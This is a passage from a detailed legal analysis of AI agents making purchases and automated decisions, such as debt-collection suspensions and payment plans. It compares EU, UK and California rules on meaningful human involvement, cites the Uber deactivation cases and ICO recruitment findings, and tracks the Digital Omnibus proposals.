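5. The company that holds her payment details checks the price and the payee against her limits and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the goods, and its payment processor checks that the payment belongs to that basket.
6. The merchant and the processor send back signed receipts.

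AP2's *Payment Mandate* lists other limits a user can set, such as a total budget for repeated purchases, how often the agent may buy, which cards it may use and on what dates. Ordinary program code has to run the checks, even if the merchant uses a language model elsewhere. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can refuse to continue until she returns and approves the purchase.

The checks enforce only what the limits specify. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of a user who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The price cap is easy to enforce, but AP2 has no built-in limit for "close to the main stage". The agent, which drafts the mandates, could turn the phrase into a list of acceptable tickets. If that list includes seats at the back and the user approves it without noticing, the purchase will pass every check.

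PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) makes the same point about a traveller who allows an agent $3,000 for a holiday. She has approved the budget but not every choice the agent makes within it. The standard it describes records the terms an agent accepts and stops riskier choices until a person approves them.

AP2's records can show what the user and each company saw, but the specification leaves others to resolve disputes. The headline of Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) calls the protocol "no help" when an agent buys something the user didn't approve. The records could still matter under a rule like article 8. A merchant that holds a mandate for gold trainers and sends blue ones could hardly claim that it thought the user expected blue. But the user would find it hard to disown a purchase that stayed within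 the limits she signed.

### What approval is for

These rules seldom require a human to approve what an agent does. Neither UETA nor the Model Law makes an ordinary contract depend on a person's approval, and AP2 lets the user be absent when the purchase is made. A company that makes a clerk approve large contracts is mainly limiting its own liability. It can set the threshold by comparing the cost of the clerk's time with the likely losses, or it can accept the risk and not use a clerk.

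The rules on automated decisions protect the person the decision is about, so a company cannot set them aside by accepting a financial risk. The Model Law does not change these rules. Under article 10, a party cannot use its automated system as an excuse for breaking another law, and UNCITRAL's guide includes data protection law among the laws this covers. A payment plan could therefore be a valid contract even if the company was not allowed to automate the decision behind it.

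Nannini and colleagues likewise find that the EU legal duties that apply to an agent depend on its field, its actions and whose rights they affect. For example, the AI Act's high-risk duties apply to an agent that pays suppliers' invoices if it also assesses someone's creditworthiness.

### The 3,000 payment plans

The arrears agent's payment plans fall under both sets of rules. The next table covers the customer who owes $90, assuming that a rule like article 8 applies and no employee is involved.

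| What the agent does | Does it bind the company? | Do the rules on automated decisions apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees three instalments, as policy allows | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Agrees six instalments, against policy | Probably yes | Probably yes |
| Agrees to settle the debt for $9 | Probably no | Probably yes |
| Refuses more time | There is no agreement to enforce | Probably yes in the UK and California, arguable in the EU |

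A repayment plan can still fail to bind the creditor for reasons unrelated to automation. English courts, for example, have traditionally been reluctant to hold a creditor to a promise of more time if the debtor gives nothing in return.

If a clerk spent three minutes approving each plan, 3,000 plans would take 150 hours a month. The company could protect its money more cheaply by programming the billing system to reject any plan that has more than three instalments or reduces the debt, much as AP2's checks reject a purchase over the cap. The agent would have to wait until the billing system has accepted a plan before offering it, since a customer might otherwise agree to terms that the system then rejects. The agent should also send her the full terms and wait for her to confirm them. That gives her a chance to correct a mistake, and under UETA it removes her special right to undo one later.

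None of this helps a customer whose message the agent misread and whose request it refused. She has no contract to enforce, and a cap on generous plans does not affect her. If the company assigned its clerk only to plans that exceeded the policy, the clerk would never see her case.

The customer might also use her own agent to negotiate. Under section 14, the two agents could agree a plan that binds both her and the company, even if she has never read it. Section 10 would not let her undo her agent's mistake, because it covers only errors an individual makes herself. The company would still have made a decision about her, and she would keep whatever rights the rules on automated decisions give her.

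## Judging whether a human is meaningfully involved

The rules on automated decisions cover a suspension or a refused payment plan only if no person played a real part in the decision. Almost any company can point to an employee somewhere in the process, so the phone company's second task is to work out whether that employee's part counts. The EU, the UK and California each have a test for this.

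### The three tests

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" but doesn't define "solely". The European regulators' WP251 guidelines define it by setting a standard for human oversight. The oversight must be more than a token gesture, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) describes similar advice from the UK regulator that reviewers should check a system's recommendation and not "routinely" apply it.

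Under Article 22A, UK law now treats a decision as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The ICO's draft guidance lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. Four appear in the table below, and the fifth is that the person assesses the decision when their assessment can still affect the outcome. A company must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, because reviewers often find a profile hard to explain or challenge. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test may become more specific.

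According to the National Law Review, California sets three conditions for a human reviewer. If the reviewer meets all three, the technology is not automated decisionmaking technology (ADMT) for that decision.

| | EU (WP251) | UK (ICO draft) | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Competence to change the decision | Training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Knows how to interpret and use the output |
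| Information | All the relevant data | The relevant data and factors on which the decision was based | The output and any other relevant information |
| Power | Authority to change the decision | Ability to influence the outcome, with discretion and authority to alter it | Authority to make or change the decision on the basis of her analysis |
| Legal force | Regulators' guidelines | Draft guidance on a statutory test | Binding regulation |

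The second row could decide the case of the customer who paid by bank transfer, even though the three tests look almost the same. A clerk who checks all the data the arrears agent relied on will find a balance, a payment history and no recent payment, and she will agree with the agent because the transfer was never in that data. Her review meets the ICO's criterion, read literally, but not California's, which also requires her to analyse other relevant information. WP251 suggests the same requirement. The ICO might well reply that a missing payment is relevant data too. A company would be wise to adopt the wider reading everywhere.

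The ICO also says the person must be involved before the company applies the decision, while that person can still change it. In one of its examples, a bank's system sets credit limits, and staff look at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The bank has no meaningful human involvement, so a good complaints process does not exempt a decision from the rules on automated decisions. Spot checks do not exempt it either, because some decisions are never checked. By contrast, an HR manager who reviews clocking-in data and then decides whether to warn a late employee is meaningfully involved, even though an automated system collected the data and flagged the employee.

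### What counts as evidence

The ICO tells organisations to keep a record of how the human took part. For the phone company, useful records would include:

- **Understanding:** training records, and the clerk's own account of why the agent flags accounts and when its flags tend to be wrong.
- **Information:** access logs showing which screens she opened before she approved a suspension.
- **Power:** a written delegation, plus real cases in which she overruled the agent without asking anyone.
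- **Timing:** a time stamp on her approval that precedes the order to the network controls.

Authority on paper is the easiest of these to produce and probably the least informative. For example, a clerk who has to justify every refusal to her manager, but no approvals, has a reason to avoid refusing even when she has the authority to do it. According to a National Law Review article on California's rules, relatively senior people will likely do the reviewing, since reviewers must have explicit authority to change the outcome. A company can give junior staff that authority, but it then has to accept their decisions.

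Some businesses objected that California's definition of ADMT remained too broad. The CPPA disagreed, according to its *FSOR Appendix B*.

### The Uber deactivations

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered the EU test in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated, citing fraud. Uber told them the decision was final, according to the law firm BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the drivers could no longer work through the app and lost significant income, and it also notes a lack of personal contact.

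Uber argued that people had been involved, because employees on a specialist risk team had looked into the suspected fraud. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court disagreed. It considered the employees' part little more than symbolic and found that Uber had made deactivation decisions by automated means alone.

Drivers cannot see what a risk team does with their files. The GDPR makes the controller responsible for demonstrating compliance, so a company that relies on human involvement should expect to have to prove that involvement. A written procedure is limited evidence because it describes what reviewers are supposed to do, and a court will want to know what somebody did in the particular driver's case.

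WP251 does not require the reviewer to talk to the person affected. But a reviewer who never hears from the driver has little to go on except the data that raised the suspicion, and she will tend to find the data suspicious too. The phone company's clerk has the same problem if she does not read a customer's message explaining that her employer has cut her hours.

After losing the argument about human involvement, Uber had to explain decisions that it had treated as human ones, and the court rejected trade secrecy as a reason to withhold the relevant information. In October 2023 a court found that Uber had not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The judgment on human involvement does not bind courts outside the Netherlands, and it depends heavily on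 its facts. But Uber's arrangement, in which a specialist team reviews what software has flagged, is common.

### Employers who thought people were deciding

The ICO found the same mistake in recruitment. Between March 2025 and January 2026, more than 30 employers voluntarily told it how they used automation in hiring. *Recruitment rewired*, which the ICO published in March 2026, concludes that many employers using automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", although most of them believed that their tools only supported decisions.

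The employers had a reason to believe this. The tools scored each candidate's written answers or skills tests, but a hiring manager reviewed the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through to the next stage. However, the employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications, and the ICO often saw signs that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates at all.

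The *Meaningful human involvement* chapter of the ICO's report gives the example of a tool that marks candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review all the scores, but in practice she concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO classes the red rejections as solely automated. In another example, a recruiter reviews every candidate's score, profile and answers, with access to their CVs, and then decides. The ICO counts this as meaningful involvement, although the tool ranked the candidates first.

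So one manager using one process and one screen can produce both human and automated decisions, and the automated ones go to the people who lose out. A clerk at the phone company could easily do the same by studying the accounts she finds puzzling and approving without scrutiny the ones that look like ordinary non-payment, including the account of the customer who paid by bank transfer.

The study doesn't show how common the mistake is. The employers volunteered, the ICO did not audit them, and it writes "many" and "most" without giving counts. Volunteers might be more careful than other employers, or they might have had doubts and wanted advice. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 UK HR and talent professionals reported automating rejections entirely, but that figure covers automation they acknowledged, not automation they had failed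 to recognise. The study does show that employers willing to discuss their systems with the regulator could still misclassify them. Sixteen companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations by the end of March, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026).

The ICO says employers can correct this either by involving a person meaningfully in every candidate's case or by accepting that the decisions are automated and applying the legal safeguards.

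### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act addresses a different question about human oversight. It requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capabilities and limits, notice malfunctions, interpret output correctly, disregard, override or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also stay aware of automation bias. The oversight needed depends on the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

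The Act requires human approval of each decision only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face. At least two competent people must then normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. Since the legislators required case-by-case approval here, they evidently chose not to require it for other high-risk uses.

A company can therefore comply with Article 14 and still be taking solely automated decisions under the GDPR. Suppose the arrears agent counts as high-risk because it assesses customers' creditworthiness before offering them instalments. A supervisor who watches a dashboard, understands the system and can halt it might be all that Article 14 requires, but she has played no part in refusing a particular customer's request. Conversely, a company whose clerk carefully decides every case may still fall short of Article 14 if the clerk cannot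 stop the agent when it starts sending wrong reports to the credit bureau at night.

### Whether supervision protects people better

Baum and Laux argue that good supervision may be better than nominal approval. For example, suppose 12 of the month's 240 suspensions are wrong. A clerk who approves each one in four seconds spends 16 minutes a month and probably catches none. Now suppose that suspensions take effect by default, and a supervisor spends 20 hours a month reviewing the 60 accounts most likely to be wrong, such as those where the bank holds a payment that nobody has matched to a customer. If nine of the 12 errors are among those 60 and she spots them all, three customers wrongly lose their lines instead of 12.

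The comparison is unfair, though, because it gives the supervisor 75 times as many hours. An approver with 20 hours would have five minutes for each of the 240 accounts, which may be enough to check each one for an unmatched payment, and she might catch all 12. Supervision also depends on knowing where the errors are, so the supervisor who looks for unmatched payments will not find the customers whose messages the agent misread.

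A better argument for supervision concerns honesty more than accuracy. A company that admits its decisions are automated has to apply the required safeguards, including a way for customers to reach a person, but one with a nominal approver thinks it is exempt. Its customers get no real check before the decision and may have no right to one afterwards. The employers the ICO examined were in this position, and the regulator concluded that they needed more safeguards than it had seen in place.

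On balance, nominal approval is the worst of the arrangements. Supervision is reasonable only for a company that accepts the legal consequences, because suspensions that no one examined are still not human decisions. Real approval protects the individual customer best when the company has time for it, provided that reviewers notice errors, which needs to be tested by experiment.

### Plans, batches and summaries

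Agents give a company new ways to involve a person too early, too superficially or with too little information. The ICO opened a call for evidence on agentic AI on 8 October 2026 and accepted responses until 20 November. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*, reports that the document covers six themes, including automated decision-making. The document is not binding, but the responses will inform a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

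Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that five of the call's 30 requests for evidence concern automated decisions. The most specific is about how logging supports compliant decisions that run through several stages. This is a sensible question for agents, since a log may be the only way to show at which stage a person became involved and what was still undecided then. Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, reports that Richard Nevinson of the ICO has warned that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so for now companies have to apply the March draft to agents themselves.

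Suppose a clerk approves the agent's whole plan for one customer at the start, including escalation to suspension if the customer does not pay. This comes closer to meaningful involvement than designing the system does, because the clerk is considering a particular customer. But the clerk approves suspension before the facts that will matter exist, since the customer has not yet written about her reduced hours or missed an instalment. The agent may also revise the plan after it is approved. The clerk's approval could count if the plan left nothing to judge later. Otherwise, the agent has to stop and ask again at the last step where the outcome is still open.

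**Approving a batch.** The clerk can validly approve 12 suspensions with one click if she has first opened and considered all 12 accounts. The ICO wants reviewers to apply its criteria every time they make a decision about a person, which rules out judging a list by its total or by a few of its entries. A batch screen makes it quicker to approve the whole list than to consider each account. It also leaves weaker evidence, because a single time stamp for 12 people cannot show that she considered any of them. The company could address this by having her record a result for each account before the button becomes available, although she could still click through without reading.

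A clerk who sees only the agent's summary can check whether the recommendation follows from it, but not whether the summary is true. It will leave out whatever the agent missed and repeat whatever it misread. This is the hardest of these problems to notice, because the clerk may be conscientious and take her time. Her review still fails California's requirement to analyse other relevant information, and it probably fails the European tests too, since she never considers the underlying data. Showing her the customer's own words and the payment records would fix this, provided that ordinary program code fetches them without passing them through the agent.

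An agent may also choose which cases a person sees, since companies often have it handle the clear cases and refer the doubtful ones to staff. Even if the clerk decides every referred case properly, no person has decided the rest. The agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, as when it was wrongly confident that the customer had not paid.

### Three set-ups for the arrears agent

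With 20 working days in a month, the 240 suspensions come to 12 a day. The phone company could have a person handle them in any of these ways.

Under queue approval, no suspension takes effect until a clerk approves it. Each morning she sees 12 account numbers, the agent's recommendation and a two-line summary. She can reject any suspension, and she usually finishes within a minute.

*Sampled supervision.* All 12 suspensions take effect at five o'clock unless a supervisor cancels them. She picks three a day, reads their files thoroughly and can cancel any suspension on her own authority.

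Under case review, a trained clerk must open the account, search for unmatched payments and read the customer's messages before any suspension takes effect. She can cancel the suspension or offer new terms without asking anyone, and she writes down her reason. At ten minutes a case, the reviews take two hours a day, or 40 hours a month.

California's rules do not cover suspensions, so in the last column of the next table we assume that the company uses the same set-up for payment plans.

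| Set-up | EU | UK | California (payment plans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue approval | Not meaningful | Not meaningful | Not human involvement |
| Sampled supervision | Meaningful only for the cases she reads | Meaningful only for the cases she reads | Human involvement only for the cases she reads |
| Case review | Probably meaningful | Probably meaningful | Probably human involvement |

Queue approval fails the test for meaningful human involvement, although it is the only one of the three that many companies would readily describe as having a human in the loop. The clerk has the power to say no, but she lacks the information she needs to judge the decision and does not use the time she has to review it. Giving her a longer summary would not change the result.

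Under sampled supervision, the supervisor reads 60 files a month and the other 180 suspensions are solely automated. It is simpler and safer to apply the safeguards for automated decisions to all 240 than to treat the two groups differently, because a customer cannot tell which group she is in and the company would need a reliable record for each.

Case review should pass. But a court could reasonably call the clerk's part symbolic, as the Amsterdam court did with Uber's reviewers, if her records showed that she had approved every suspension for six months, including some where an unmatched payment was plainly visible on her screen. The company therefore has to measure the quality of her reviews rather than rely on the design of the process alone.

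The time needed for review also depends on the type of decision. Reviewing suspensions takes forty hours a month, about a quarter of one employee's time. At the same ten minutes each, reviewing the 3,000 payment plans would take 500 hours, the work of roughly three full-time employees, not counting refusals. A Californian company might sensibly keep those decisions automated and prepare to meet the ADMT requirements. Min notes in *The ADM moment* that, from 1 January 2027, these include notice before use, an opt-out or an appeal to a person, and an explanation of the outcome.

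## Finding out whether an agent may decide without a human

If nobody is meaningfully involved in a significant decision, the phone company has to find out whether the law lets its agent decide alone. The EU forbids this unless an exception applies. The UK now allows most such decisions if the company provides safeguards. California allows them but requires the company to notify consumers and, in many cases, let them opt out. Other laws require a human for a few kinds of decision.

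In the EU and the UK, a company that is allowed to automate a decision still needs a lawful basis for processing the data, such as performing the contract or pursuing a legitimate interest that the customer's interests do not override.

### The EU's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right, so on one reading a company could automate freely until somebody objected. The CJEU rejected that reading in *SCHUFA*, where it called the rule a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition has three exceptions:

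- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract between the person and the controller;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

A company that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

Businesses will usually look first to the contract exception, which depends on the word "necessary". European regulators interpret the word narrowly in their WP251 guidelines. If another effective and less intrusive method would achieve the same goal, the automated decision is not necessary, however much money automation saves. The regulators accept that volume can make human involvement impractical, as when an employer receives tens of thousands of applications for a post and needs software to draw up a shortlist.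 *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) notes that an equally effective human alternative can be relevant to whether automation was necessary.

The company has to show that the arrears agent's decisions serve its contract with the customer and that they have to be automated. Suspending a line for non-payment is arguably part of carrying out the phone contract. But a trained clerk could review each day's suspensions in two hours, so it is hard to argue that human review is impractical. The case for automation is stronger for payment plans, because reviewing them all would take 500 hours a month and a customer who writes at midnight benefits from an immediate answer. But a company can't make automation necessary by employing too few clerks, and the guidelines don't specify how many hours of review are too many.

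If a report to the credit bureau counts as a significant decision, the contract exception probably does not cover it, however many reports the company makes. These reports help future lenders and may encourage customers to pay, but the company can provide and bill for a phone service without them.

The exception for decisions authorised by law applies only if the law authorises the automated decision itself and includes safeguards. A national rule that lets phone companies disconnect people who do not pay would not be enough. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as examples of where the exception can apply.

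Consent is valid only if the customer has a real choice. The company could let her choose between an automated answer now on whether she can pay in instalments and a clerk's answer within two days. If she understands the offer and chooses the automated answer, her consent covers that answer even if it is a refusal. A clause deep in the phone contract would not be explicit consent, and few people would freely agree to let software cut off their phone.

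Article 22 sets tighter limits for *special categories* of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion and trade union membership. An automated decision may use them only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and both require suitable safeguards. An agent that reads ordinary prose will come across such data even when nobody has requested it. If a customer explains that she fell behind on payments during chemotherapy, and the agent considers her illness when it decides on instalments, the company can no longer rely on the contract exception alone. The company could have the agent pass such messages to a clerk, but the agent would first have to recognise them, and the company would still need a legal ground for using the health data.

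### The UK's general permission

The UK has moved from prohibiting significant automated decisions by default to allowing them. Under Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, a company may make such decisions without showing that automation is necessary, but it must give the person information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Ministers can add to these safeguards by regulation.

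Article 22B keeps two restrictions. The first concerns special categories of data. A solely automated decision may use them, even in part, only in two situations:

- the person has explicitly consented to the processing on which the decision is based;
- the decision is necessary for a contract with her, or the law requires or authorises it, and the processing is also necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

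The customer who mentioned chemotherapy therefore has much the same protection in the UK as in the EU.

Article 22B also bars solely automated significant decisions where the company relies on a *recognised legitimate interest*, a new lawful basis for purposes such as detecting crime, responding to emergencies and protecting vulnerable people. A company that uses this basis does not have to weigh its own interest against the customer's, as it would with an ordinary legitimate interest. If the phone company relied on it to block numbers suspected of fraud, a human would have to be involved in the decision. To let its agent decide alone, the company could rely on an ordinary legitimate interest instead and do the weighing. Ordinary debt collection would rest on the contract or on an ordinary legitimate interest, so the restriction would not affect it.

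The EU company must justify automation before its agent suspends anyone, but in the UK the agent can suspend the customer who had paid by bank transfer. The mistake is then found only if she uses her right to challenge the suspension or the company notices it some other way.

### California's notice and opt-out

California doesn't generally forbid automated decisions. From 1 January 2027, a business that uses automated decision-making technology for a significant decision must tell consumers beforehand and let them opt out. If a consumer opts out in advance, the business may not use the technology for that decision about her, and if she opts out later, it must stop within 15 business days. An agent that handles payment plans would therefore need to check a list of opt-outs before it starts on an account.

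The main exception to the opt-out rule is likely to matter more than the rule itself. A business does not have to offer an opt-out if consumers can appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. Narrower exceptions cover hiring and admissions, and the allocation of work and pay, if the technology works for its purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

A company has good reason to prefer appeals to advance opt-outs. If a tenth of the 3,000 customers who agree plans opted out in advance, clerks would have to decide 300 cases, which would take 50 hours at ten minutes each. Appeals would come mostly from people the agent had refused, because customers who got the plan they asked for would have little reason to appeal. Offering only appeals is therefore cheaper for the company, and clerks spend their time on the people with most to complain about. However, it leaves customers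 no way to avoid the automated decision.

### Laws that require a human to decide

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds federal departments and would not apply to a phone company. It sorts decisions into four levels by their likely impact, from brief and reversible at level I to irreversible and perpetual at level IV. A system may decide alone at levels I and II, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV. On this scale, a suspension that takes minutes to reverse might fall within level II, which would let the agent decide alone. The Treasury Board revises the directive from time to time, so a department should check the current wording.

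California's health insurance law SB 1120 restricts AI decisions that go against the patient. Since January 2025, it has barred health plans and insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may make that determination, so a reviewer needs clinical training as well as the authority to say no.

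The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of someone who works through an app. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it has no exceptions for contract or consent, so it is much stricter for the decisions it covers. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

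On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. It would have replaced the right in Article 22 with a conditional permission, under which a significant decision "may be based solely on automated processing" if one of the exceptions applied. It would also have let the contract exception apply even if the decision could be taken in some other way.

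The Commission presented this as a clarification. In explanatory text reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), it states that a company may automate a decision even if a human could also take it. If several automated methods are equally effective, the company should use the least intrusive, but this condition does not require comparing them with human decision-making.

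EDRi's *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), from a network of digital rights groups, objects that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. This objection may overstate the effect of the first change, since the list of exceptions stayed the same and the permission applied "only where" one of them was met. The new meaning of "necessary" would have had a larger practical effect, because the phone company could no longer have lost the argument over its 240 suspensions just because a clerk has two hours a day to review them.

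The Council, which represents the member states' governments, and the European Parliament must both agree to the proposal. In February 2026 a Council draft dropped the proposed rewrite of Article 22. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* welcomed the deletion and urged governments not to reopen the subject.

They reopened it within two months. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) explains that in April the country chairing the Council proposed a compromise at the request of several governments. The compromise kept the prohibition and the wording of a right, but a recital would state that automation can be "necessary" even if a human could take the decision. The draft of 21 May, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), restores the right not to be subject to automated decisions, along with the rights to human intervention and to contest the outcome. Its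 recital still states that the availability of a human does not prevent automation.

A recital helps courts interpret an article but does not bind them in the same way. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours reform, criticises the shift of much of what remains of the Commission's other GDPR changes into recitals and regulators' guidance. A court that wanted to keep the strict test under Article 22 could do so more easily against a recital than against the Commission's original wording.

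*EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reports that member states' ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's summary, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and security incident reporting, but does not mention Article 22. The May wording therefore indicates what governments were considering in the spring, but the October text, document 14756/26, may not repeat it.

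*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a new article in the October text that would let companies rely on a legitimate interest to process personal data when they develop or operate an AI system. This might give the arrears agent a lawful basis for reading billing records, but it would presumably not let the agent suspend a line on its own, because Article 22 is a separate requirement.

Parliament is further behind. On 25 June, its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and in early October Ströbele Romero described the camps as still far apart in *EU-Staaten entscheiden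 über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026). Cornelißen reports that Parliament is likely to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only after that, so companies have to work with the existing Article 22 for now.

### The Uber case under the Commission's text

The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the Digital Omnibus. Turki reports on a study for the European Trade Union Institute in which Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec tried to fill part of that gap. They examined how four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or successful claims might have gone under the proposed amendments. One case involved the deactivated Uber drivers.

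In the real case, Uber lost on the question of human involvement for three of the four drivers. The study finds that the Commission's text would have put Uber in a stronger position. Uber could have admitted that software deactivated the accounts and argued that this was lawful because automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers, even if a human could have made the decision.

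The argument could plausibly change this way, but that doesn't establish that Uber would have won. A court would still have had to accept that the contract required these deactivations, and Uber would still have owed the drivers a human reviewer and a chance to contest the decision. The choice of cases also limits the study. Workers or regulators had succeeded in all four, so a change in the law could only leave the result the same or make it worse for workers. The study could not have shown any benefit, such as faster decisions for people whom an automated system treats well.

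In member states that have put the Platform Work Directive into effect, a platform needs a human to deactivate an account, whatever happens to Article 22. The Uber example is therefore less typical of what would happen next. The phone company's customers have no equivalent protection, so the Commission's text might matter more to them than to the drivers.

The study also found that the Omnibus would give companies broader grounds to refuse requests for personal data, for instance when a worker wants evidence for an employment dispute. The drivers had used such requests to learn how Uber's systems treated them. A looser rule on automated decisions would do more harm if it also became harder for people to find out that software had decided their case.

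### How much room automation should have

Supporters of the Commission's text rightly point out that a human could take nearly any decision that software takes, given enough time. If that always meant automation was not "necessary", the contract exception would cover almost nothing, and companies could not tell in advance which decisions were safe to automate. They might respond by adding a human who approves decisions in name only. The Commission estimates that the whole package could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, though that figure covers far more than Article 22.

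Opponents answer that the strict test makes a company consider having a human decide before anyone is harmed. Without it, much would depend on what the contract requires, and the company writes the contract. Regulators could still assess what the service objectively needs, as they already do when companies claim a contract as their lawful basis, but they would lose the simplest question to ask a company, which is whether a person could have done this just as well. An interview in The Paypers' *The digital omnibus and the stability of Europe's data governance framework* also describes the changes as recalibrating the role of automated decisions in the GDPR, which is more than a clarification.

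The two sides disagree most about whether a right to challenge a decision can replace a check beforehand. A genuine check beforehand covers everyone, while a right to challenge helps only people who understand what happened and have time to complain, and only after the decision has taken effect.

The case for the looser test seems strong when the agent grants what the customer asked for. She loses nothing if nobody reviews the decision to let her pay in three instalments, and waiting two days for a review might cost her a late fee. The case is much weaker for suspensions, because the customer suffers the full effect of a mistake until somebody corrects it. SB 1120 already makes a similar distinction, but neither the existing Article 22 nor the Commission's version does.

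### What the arrears agent may do alone

The next table applies when no person is meaningfully involved, the agent uses no special categories of data, and the UK company does not rely on a recognised legitimate interest. "With safeguards" means that the customer can at least reach a person and contest the decision.

| Act | EU | UK | California, from 1 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends a reminder | Yes | Yes | Yes |
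| Agrees a payment plan | Yes with explicit consent; otherwise arguable. With safeguards | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, with notice and either an opt-out or an appeal to a person |
| Refuses a payment plan | Yes with explicit consent; otherwise doubtful. With safeguards | Yes, with safeguards | Yes, with notice and either an opt-out or an appeal to a person |
| Reports the customer to a credit bureau | Probably no, if the report is a significant decision | Yes, with safeguards | Yes; the ADMT rules probably do not apply |
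| Suspends the line | Probably no | Yes, with safeguards | Yes; the ADMT rules do not apply |

In the EU, the company would do best to have a clerk decide every suspension and, unless it is confident that *SCHUFA* does not apply to them, every credit report. At ten minutes each, the reports would add 100 hours a month to the 40 that suspensions take, for a total of nearly one full-time job. The agent can keep deciding payment plans if customers can choose between its instant answer and a clerk's decision. Customers who choose the clerk or mention an illness would add to the workload.

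The UK company does not need to involve a clerk before any of these acts, unless a decision uses special categories of data and neither condition in Article 22B applies. It needs enough staff to deal with people who object afterwards.

If the EU adopts the looser meaning of "necessary", the company's case for automating suspensions would improve considerably, because the clerk's two hours a day would no longer count against it. Its case for automating credit reports would improve much less, because the phone contract doesn't need them and every draft still requires a decision to be necessary for the contract.

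## Working out which assessments are due, and from whom

Before the arrears agent goes live, the phone company has to work out which written assessments it must complete. The GDPR and UK GDPR may require a DPIA, California may require a risk assessment, and the EU AI Act may require a *fundamental rights impact assessment* (FRIA), which examines how a high-risk AI system could affect rights such as equal treatment. The controller is responsible for the DPIA and the deployer for the FRIA, so the company first needs to know which roles it holds.

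### Running an agent on another firm's model

Most agents send data to outside services. The provider of a hosted language model is a processor and the credit bureau is probably a separate controller, but some services have no role under data protection law. The AEPD's example is a service that returns only general information, such as opening hours, and cannot link the request to a person. If another firm supplies the whole agent as a service, that firm is a processor and the firms it relies on are sub-processors.

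The company has to map where its agent sends data and record each party's role. A processor does not have to carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), but its contract must require it to help the controller with one.

Roles under the AI Act depend on who designed the system and for what purpose. If the phone company buys an agent made for debt collection, the supplier is the provider and the company is only the deployer. If it buys a general office assistant and uses it to judge whether customers can afford instalments, it may become the provider as well. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies one. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the article with its latest changes.

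Whether the purpose has changed depends partly on how the supplier markets its product. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a supplier that presents its system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, counts as intending those uses. A ban in the terms of service makes no difference if the sales material promotes the banned use. The phone company could therefore become a provider or remain a deployer of the same office assistant, depending on the supplier's brochure, so it should keep a copy of the brochure.

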